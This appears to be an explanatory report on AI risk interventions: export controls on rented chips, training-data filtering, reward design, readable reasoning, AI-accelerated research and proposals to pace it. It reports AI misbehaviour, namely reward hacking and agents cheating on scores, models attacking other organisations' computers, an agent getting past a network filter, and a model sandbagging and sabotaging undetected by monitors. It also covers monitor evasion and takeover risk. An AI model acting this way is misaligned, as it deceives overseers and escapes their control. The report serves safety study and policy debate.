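ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. It had estimated more than a third in April, before it adopted a new model of China's total supply. Rented chips tend to be in bigger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they make up about a third of the compute that could train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative.

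It measures the rule's effect as a delay in compute. If Chinese companies would have reached a certain amount of compute in March without the rule, but reach it in June with the rule, the delay is three months. The calculation includes only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, because frontier training needs large ones. For every ten percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops, the delay at the end of 2028 grows by a bit more than a month.

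The result therefore depends on how much renting the rule stops, given what its wording covers, how much officials license and how much customers evade it. Suppose the wording covers 95% of renting, officials license a fifth of that, and customers evade the rule for a quarter of the rest. The rule then stops 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 57%, of renting and gains roughly six months. If the wording covers only half, officials license two-fifths of that, and customers evade the rule for half of the rest, it stops 15% and gains less than two months. These shares are invented, but nobody has good figures to replace them, and ChinaTalk attributes about half the spread in its results to this uncertainty.

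The lower result is a concern for several reasons. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from one customer with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A generous reading of the exemption for recommender systems could cover much of that compute, and officials would have to work out whether a given chip was ranking videos or training a model. Customers can also use intermediaries. US authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed, a firm that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies are already exploring ways to rent computing capacity in the US and Europe through local firms without obvious ties to China, according to Hindustan Times.

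It is unclear whether Commerce wants to enforce the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A week after the rule appeared, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal partly about diverted chips. ChinaTalk doubted, for this reason, that the rule would be enforced.

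Businesses have reacted anyway. Bankers are reconsidering loans for a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance to use. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to an unnamed source cited in The Business Times. Z.AI's flagship model is also late, but a source there attributed the delay so far partly to American defences against distillation, so the rule shouldn't be credited with all of it.

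Delaying a developer's access to compute also may not delay its capabilities, because a developer that is short of chips can still distil or steal a better model. ChinaTalk expects that the rule may lead Chinese labs to try harder to steal weights and methods. In that case, the rule would reduce training on rented chips but increase attempts at theft.

### Which catastrophes this could prevent

Compute controls affect the first step that the main threat models share, which is training a model with a dangerous ability. A worldwide limit on large training runs would delay that step for everyone, while export controls mainly change who trains the model. Amazon does not expect to have enough computing power to meet demand in 2026 or 2027, so a chip that an American company may not sell to China will go to another customer, most likely an American one.

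The effect on loss of control therefore depends on what American developers do with a longer lead. They could use six extra months to test a model properly and repair its safeguards. They could also use the additional chips to build the next model sooner, in which case a dangerous model might arrive earlier than it would without the controls. 80,000 Hours argues, more hopefully, that the US has room to slow down because China keeps up only with American help. That is a good answer to the claim that slowing down is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone will slow down.

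The controls would help against misuse by a state that needs large amounts of compute. BIS cited weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among its reasons for the rule. The controls would also delay any dangerous new models that Chinese developers might otherwise publish for anyone to download. They would hardly affect a small group that already has a capable open-weight model, because a few servers are enough to run one, and removing its safeguards takes far less compute than training it did. Sastry and colleagues recognised a similar gap for specialised models, which can be dangerous in one field, such as military use, even though they take little compute to train.

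Controlling computing capacity could help or hinder a seizure of power. Customer checks and reports of large training runs could reveal that a small group was training a model nobody else could match. But whoever decides who gets chips has considerable power, and a government that could remotely switch off other people's chips would have even more.

### Guardrails against surveillance and concentrated power

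Sastry and colleagues took these dangers seriously enough to propose five guardrails:

- Leave small-scale AI computing, and computing that has nothing to do with AI, out of the controls.
- Develop and use methods of monitoring that protect privacy and trade secrets.
- Control compute only for risks that justify acting before any harm has happened.
- Review regularly which chips and technologies the controls cover.
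- Give every control substantive limits and fair procedures.

Under the first guardrail, a university laboratory below the threshold can run its own model without telling the government, but so can a terrorist group with one server. Lowering the threshold far enough to detect the group would mean monitoring an enormous number of innocent people. It probably still wouldn't work, since ordinary computers can run many small models, so other defences have to deal with such groups.

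The November rule follows some of this advice. Its threshold excludes small users, and its checks cover customers' identity and ownership rather than the content of their work. It does worse on procedure. BIS invited comments for 60 days but put the rule into effect without waiting for them, and it will consider licences for rented compute case by case without stating what would count for or against an applicant. That makes it hard for a data centre in Malaysia to know whether it will get permission, and for outsiders to know whether officials refused a customer because of danger or because of who its competitors were.

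## Choices made in training

Controls on chips affect who can train a powerful model and when. What the model knows and how it tends to behave depend mostly on technical decisions its developer makes before release. The developer decides which texts to leave out of the training data, what behaviour to reward, and whether to keep the model's reasoning readable to people.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the data

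Developers usually add safeguards after pre-training. They train the model to refuse dangerous questions, such as how to make a virus more infectious, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can recover it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples. Even methods designed to suppress the knowledge have usually failed within a few hundred steps (adjustments of the weights) of fine-tuning. If developers leave the dangerous texts out of pre-training, an attacker has to teach the model the subject.

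In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They wanted to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program searched every document for terms typical of that subject and flagged the roughly 8% that contained enough of them to need another look. In the strictest version of the experiment, the researchers removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a small language model reread the flagged documents for the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

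The researchers then gave the models a multiple-choice test on biology related to weapons. They had to repair the test first, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The filtered models did much worse on the repaired test than an unfiltered one, and no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers. Their general knowledge and common sense were about as good as the unfiltered model's.

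Next the researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The models learned some of it, but still scored well below the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after pre-training had failed more than ten times sooner. However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that good text would be harder to get than computing power, and might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That would stop many amateurs, but a rich group such as Aum Shinrikyo could have afforded it.

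Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied with the question. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. An attacker could do the same by pasting in a paper or connecting the model to a search engine. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, stopped models from using the supplied text this way. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

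When the University of Oxford (2025) announced these results, Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That was too strong, since the models did learn during the attack. O'Brien (2026) now worries that the paper was too optimistic, and writes that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe. In 2025 he had argued that a model with a search tool would add little, because an attacker could use the search tool directly. He has since changed his mind, partly because AI agents help him enormously in his own work even though he already knows how to code, which shows that doing a job takes more than having the information.

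### Does filtering work on larger models?

Two follow-up studies from 2026 used smaller models and used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. An unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model (1.8 billion weights), compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

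The other result is less encouraging. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, then needed only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. This does not directly contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because the ability to predict the wording of papers in general is probably easier to regain than the ability to answer questions about particular facts. But it means that a claim about how much fine-tuning a filter withstands is not very informative without a definition of recovery.

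Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger method. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. This increased the amount of fine-tuning needed about 20 times, to 2.1 million tokens. At the smallest size they tried, the method only tripled the amount needed. Even so, 2.1 million tokens is about 0.01% of the text in the model's original training.

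The closest thing to a full-scale test comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which said in October 2026 that it had removed data about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model more than 400 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures. The failure rate doubled, but the model still did better than its predecessor. Nobody independent has verified these figures. The effect may have been so modest because Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, many of which are also used to find software flaws.

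Filtering might be less effective for larger models, despite the trend that Rathi and Radford found. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks whether models that learn more from each example will need more thorough filtering, and whether they could work out dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, from harmless texts on ordinary chemistry.

Some developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences, already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and that those of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

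Filtering has been much less successful at changing what a model is willing to do. Models trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a tendency such as complying with harmful requests does not depend on any particular text. Developers mostly rely on rewards to change a model's tendencies.

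### How a model learns to satisfy the measure

Suppose a developer wants a model to repair faulty programs. People cannot read millions of attempts, so software runs tests on each repair and gives the model a point if they all pass. The model can earn the point by fixing the fault, or by writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, which is called reward hacking. Training makes whichever behaviour earns points more likely, so it can reinforce both. If a test is wrong and no correct repair can pass it, the model can only earn a point on that task by cheating.

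The developer can correct faulty tests and penalize cheating, but this works only on cheating it can detect. If a checker catches every trick except one, training makes the other tricks rarer but still rewards the remaining one. A model that has learned to score well by ignoring the purpose of a task might also ignore the limits on what it may do, which could lead to loss of control.

Something similar may have contributed to the cases in which Anthropic's models attacked other organisations' computers, though Anthropic could not identify a single cause. The company hypothesises that better training environments have made its newer models' reasoning less biased. Its checks before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. It has since added several tests, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going beyond the targets it has permission to attack.

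### Ten known failures and the hidden ones

In August 2026, researchers working with Anthropic reported that AI could find better training methods largely by itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten problems that researchers can already measure, including deception, reward hacking and agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel:

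1. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and a list of the other agents' results, then wrote up a proposed method.
2. A monitoring program checked the agent's code. It rejected methods that used test questions or copied the answers of a stronger model.
3. The agent used the method to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly fallen.
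5. The agent started again, for up to 48 hours.

The researchers also held out one benchmark for each problem and tested the best models in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, depending on the problem. The leading method improved the model's score on the held-out benchmark for all ten problems, and the methods the researchers tried on models up to 4.7 times the size still worked.

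For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking about six hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human ideas closed 20%.

This comparison favored the agents. Their figure for each problem was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans could not test and improve their ideas. The scoring also put anyone with only one attempt at a disadvantage, because a method scored zero overall unless it improved the model on every benchmark. An agent could notice this and adjust. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct contest.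 They propose that people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. This seems sensible, given that an agent costs about $4 an hour and a human researcher about $150.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is early evidence that developers could use a weaker model they trust to improve a stronger one they don't yet trust.

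The results may not carry over to failures that nobody has found, because an agent can only improve what it can score. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so a method can fix what one test measures without fixing the underlying problem. Correcting one failure can also make another worse, and nobody would notice if there were no test for the second. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked independently for days, and an agent that can try 150 methods at half an hour each could not try that many if each took days to test. A model that behaves differently when tested may also score well already.

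The researchers did not check whether the improvements last through the extensive further training on other tasks that frontier models usually go through. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more capable agent might. The study is good news about problems that researchers already understand, and it could free people to look for others, but its ten good scores are not evidence that no others exist.

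### Keeping reasoning readable

The monitor in that study caught cheating partly by reading what the agents wrote while they worked. One agent described resubmitting its model as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Most frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes that it is going to bypass a security check, a person or another program can stop it before it acts.

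A model's written reasoning is useful to a monitor because the model relies on it to solve long problems. A standard language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces, so it has to write down partial results and read them back. People can usually follow these notes because the model learned to write from human texts. But training can change this in several ways.

Some choices developers make can make a model's reasoning harder to see. If a developer takes away points whenever the chain of thought mentions cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. Scoring only the answers and actions avoids that pressure, although it does not reward clear reasoning either. Rewards for brevity can encourage a model to skip steps or write in a shorthand that people cannot follow. A developer can also change the model's design so that it does more of its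 calculation internally. In a looped transformer, for example, information passes through the same layers several times before the model writes anything, so the model can take more steps without writing them down. Keeping such loops short would leave more of the work in the text.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reports a "substantial" decline in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, according to The Stack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding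 messages in innocent-looking text.

OpenAI also stressed that these results came largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flags depend heavily on reading the model's reasoning, some of that decline could be misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects.

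It is not clear which training choices caused the change. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers. Their main worry was that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI's researchers knew that monitoring a model's reasoning might not remain possible. According to Gizmodo, several of them, including Jakub Pachocki, had put their names to a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

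### How training choices do on the seven tests

Each of these choices affects only some routes to catastrophe. Filtering mostly makes misuse harder. Better rewards and readable reasoning mostly reduce the risk of losing control. None of them does much to prevent a seizure of power, because the people who run training can choose data and rewards that suit them.

A developer can change all of these things without anyone's permission, but the cost depends heavily on when they do it. Filtering the training data is cheap before pre-training, but doing it afterwards means paying for pre-training again. Anything the model did not learn because of filtering is also missing from every copy, including a stolen one. The main weakness of filtering against misuse is that it does not affect unfiltered models that people have already downloaded. If another developer has published an unfiltered model that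 is about as capable, an attacker can use that model instead.

Too much filtering is easier to correct than too little, especially in an open-weight model, because the developer can teach the missing subject later, as the fine-tuning experiments show. In the meantime, filtering may deprive doctors and vaccine researchers of useful help. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the models became somewhat worse at biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a closed model could partly solve this problem by letting trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing information. Going back to a more readable design is harder, since it may mean training a new model and giving up some efficiency while competitors keep theirs.

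The biggest weakness of intervening in these choices is that outsiders have trouble observing them. Several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their training data by the time *Deep Ignorance* was published, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. "Filtering" can also mean very different things. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), safety filtering means removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and the developers leave filters for individual harms to future work. An outsider who asks a closed model about a dangerous virus and gets no useful answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it.

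Outsiders know even less about rewards. They learned about the decline in Astra's readability from tests that OpenAI ran and chose to publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. To be of much use, the standard would have to specify a common test and let someone other than the developer run it.

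## The pace of AI research done by AI

Most safeguards take time to put in place. The AI industry would need to agree on a standard for readable reasoning, legislators to pass laws, evaluators to design tests, and hospitals to stock vaccines. If AI models do more and more of the research that produces the next model, dangerous abilities may arrive before these safeguards are ready. Suppose a government needs 18 months to set up a testing agency. If AI progress is twice as fast during that time, the models available when the agency opens will be as advanced as those otherwise expected after three years.

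For this reason, many people treat the use of AI in AI research as a separate intervention point. Better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, which is the kind of reinforcing loop Meadows thought people should slow. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without human help. The loop could also lead to loss of control, because a model that does the research could sabotage it or pass its own aims on to its successor. But AI can do safety research too, as the agents that found better training methods for Anthropic did, so slowing the loop could delay some safeguards as well as the dangers.

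### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 to assess how much its AI research and development had accelerated. They saw test scores of unreleased models and data on computing power, and interviewed employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

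The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

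Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, as Zvi points out, so they were probably not looking for one, which makes their judgement a little easier to trust.

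The measurement has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90% to April 2024, when developers were turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

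If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

- Capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
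- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labour has to keep growing. Cotra's guess for today is about ten times.

Anthropic's employees estimated their speed-up at about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. The match doesn't strongly support the calculation, because the employees' estimate came from informal Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence. The result is also sensitive to the second step of the calculation. If labour counted for only a third of the research effort, the boost would be the cube, or 8 to 27 times.

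OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. A November sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), tracks how often coding agents finish real research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

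The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but 25% of the time when writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but one researcher credited OpenAI's coding agent with key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

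*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about a sixth faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the frontier since late 2024. It also reports that OpenAI asked 101 research staff how much of their team they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 40%. If output is proportional to the number of people, this implies that 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person.

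METR (2026) found a similar pattern when it surveyed people who use AI at work. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, and METR suspected that even these answers were too high. Experienced programmers had previously misjudged the effect of early-2025 models, which slowed them down in METR's trials. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR reported that newer models help programmers but that the trials have become unreliable.

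The strongest reason to doubt an explosive acceleration is that research needs chips as well as labour. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argued that the length of the tasks AI can do grows in proportion to compute, so progress would slow if the supply of chips did. However, their model assumes that software cannot speed itself up without more compute, so it isn't evidence against that possibility. Naam observed that between June and October, the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents could do with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than in the best-known forecasts.

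AI has probably sped up research at both companies, but there is good evidence of a doubling only for benchmark scores at one of them. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of possible obstacles changed several times during the work.

### Calls to slow down and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately delaying the building of models above a given capability. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar call in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President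 Trump did not. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist also hoped for a slowdown.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and their colleagues take a middle position. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, but they want the government to prepare now by deciding at what point automated research becomes dangerous and by learning more about what happens inside the companies. If a company crosses that point, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Their main test for each proposal is whether it would still be worth doing if the danger never appeared.

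Companies paused some training in 2026 because of security failures, not as part of a plan to slow the field. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

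On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a wider pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. This pause shows that a company can stop training quickly when it wants to. It is weak evidence that companies would accept a long delay, because OpenAI chose when to restart and no rival had to stop.

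### Four ways to pace research

The week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, proposed four rules that the US government could impose. *How to pace the US frontier* presents the rules as tentative and lists them roughly in order of difficulty.

The simplest intervention is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. Companies could still produce training data to prepare for the end of the pause, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The group regards the pause as a stopgap.

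A more lasting rule would divide up each company's compute. At least 70% would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Customers would keep their service, and companies would keep most of their revenue. Auditors working inside the companies would check how the compute is divided. But a company could get around the rule by selling compute to a friendly firm, having that firm generate training data, and then buying the data. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

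Safety research also overlaps with ordinary research, and a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. Under the proposal, companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, so that any advance in capability would also help their competitors. But a company will not want to use its best secret methods in work it must publish, which could make the safety research less relevant to its newest models. The group would start with a safety share of 5% and raise it if the results were good.

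Instead of dividing compute, the government could let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would directly limit the use of AI to build better AI. In October, OpenAI's researchers would have had to use January's models. Even the agents they used in March finished only half as many of the two-to-four-hour tasks as October's did. The rule would also delay any opportunity for a model to sabotage research on its successor. People who doubt that AI will speed up research have less reason to object, because if they are right, the rule will do little to slow research.

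Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, though, and some cases would be unclear, such as a programmer using a new model to repair a data-processing tool that a training team also uses. Exempting safety work would give companies a way around the rule, but without an exemption, safety researchers would lose access to the best models.

Both of these rules also slow research in the same way regardless of how dangerous the moment is. The group would prefer most of the delay to come late in the process, when the risk is greatest and the models can do the most useful safety work. The compute shares are particularly weak in this respect because most of the delay they cause comes while models are still relatively limited.

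A ceiling on risk would avoid this problem. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that estimate below a limit. The company could go faster when it had good evidence of safety. It would also gain from choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people could read, or from withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving.

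The group's example of a limit is 1% per month, and it stresses that the figures behind it are only illustrative:

- It takes 1.5 years at full speed to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work.
- Going at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over.
- Good regulation could reduce that to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China.
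- Three companies are at the frontier.

Three companies working for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries a 1% risk, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99 to the 54th power, or 58%, so the total risk is 42%. The full-speed figure of 75% corresponds to about 2.5% per company per month. But a slower pace takes more months, and if the same 1% limit applied for two and a half years, the total risk could reach 60%. The monthly limit would have to fall as the period grew longer, or the extra months could cancel the benefit of slowing down.

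For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The more practical difficulty is that nobody can measure AI risk to within a percentage point. Companies would press assessors for low numbers, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A limit on near-term risk might also give companies little reason to do long-term safety research.

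Even experts with good access can disagree about a simpler threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning line. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert objects more broadly that nobody can measure where the frontier is. That is a problem for any rule that depends on a capability index, but it matters less for the compute shares, because auditors can count chips.

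The AI Futures Project is confident that strong pacing should begin once AI can fully automate coding, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether it should begin now. One risk of waiting is that people may recognise the milestone only after more dangerous ones have passed.

### How much a compute cut slows progress

Suppose a company has to cut its research compute for experiments, AI researchers and training runs to a tenth each. Its progress would probably slow by less than a factor of ten, because it keeps its existing model and its researchers can still improve the software.

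In a simple model of how these effects combine, let *E* be the effective compute that has gone into the company's best model, used here as a proxy for the model's capability. Let *T* be the compute the company uses for training each year, and *S* the efficiency of its software. *E* increases by *TS* each year, so capability grows at the relative rate *TS/E*.

Software improves at a rate proportional to *C^a / S^b*, where *C* is the compute for experiments and *S* is the current level of software. The exponent *a* is the elasticity of research effort to compute, so if *a* is 0.6, a 1% cut in compute reduces research effort by about 0.6%. The exponent *b* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as software gets better.

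Suppose one company reaches capability *E* with full compute, and another reaches it with 1/*k* as much. Neither gets more chips afterwards. Let *N* be how many times slower the smaller company progresses from *E*.

1. Right after the cut, progress falls by the full factor *k*. It then partly recovers, until capability and software grow at the same rate.
2. At that point the smaller company has *T/k* instead of *T*, but its rate *TS/E* is only *N* times lower. Its software must therefore be *k/N* times better, which makes sense because it had to reach the same capability with less hardware.
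3. Its software improves more slowly for two reasons. Less compute for experiments slows it by *k^a*. Having already found more of the easy ideas slows it by a further *(k/N)^b*.
4. Capability and software grow at the same rate, so *N = k^a × (k/N)^b*. Rearranging gives *N = k^((a+b)/(1+b))*.

With a tenfold cut, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.8, the exponent is 1.4/1.8 and progress is about six times slower. If ideas did not get harder to find, progress would be about four times slower. If they got harder to find extremely quickly, the slowdown would approach tenfold. Simulations with a version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model gave a median slowdown of about sixfold, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Much of the uncertainty is about how fast software is improving now. The value of *a* comes from polling AI researchers.

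The real slowdown could be larger than the formula's estimate, because the formula treats training as one continuous run. Companies sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, which would take much longer with a tenth of the compute.

The formula also helps to judge the proposed compute shares. Suppose a company now uses 60% of its compute for research and training. The rule would leave it 5%, and the AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5%. By the formula, this sixfold cut, from 60% to an effective 10%, would slow progress to about a quarter of its former speed. The group's 1.5 years of full-speed development would then take roughly six years. Cutting research compute by only a tenth would slow progress by about 8%.

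### Does more time lower the risk?

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith gives the basic argument for restraint, which is that safety research takes time. If developers don't have enough time at each stage to make sure the next models won't destroy humanity, they will fail, even if AI does most of the safety work. Someone who accepts that such a situation is realistic but rejects any slowdown has no plan for surviving it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants people to start now by at least building the ability to restrain AI development, so that they can use it if the evidence gets worse.

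He does not think restraint is always good. It delays the benefits of AI, which could include cures for people who are ill today. International controls could concentrate power in whoever runs them, and badly designed ones could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Extra time also does little good if companies don't use it for safety. This is the main reason to combine a limit on research with a minimum share for safety work.

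#### Unused compute and a later jump

One objection to a slowdown is that developers may quickly make up the lost progress when it ends. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, distinguishes two phases of AI development. In the earlier phase, developers can train much bigger models by spending more. In the later phase, they already spend as much as they are willing to on each training run, and growth depends on cheaper hardware. If a limit keeps developers in the earlier phase until their models are close to dangerous abilities, they can make a sudden jump when it ends. Gloor still favours immediate action.

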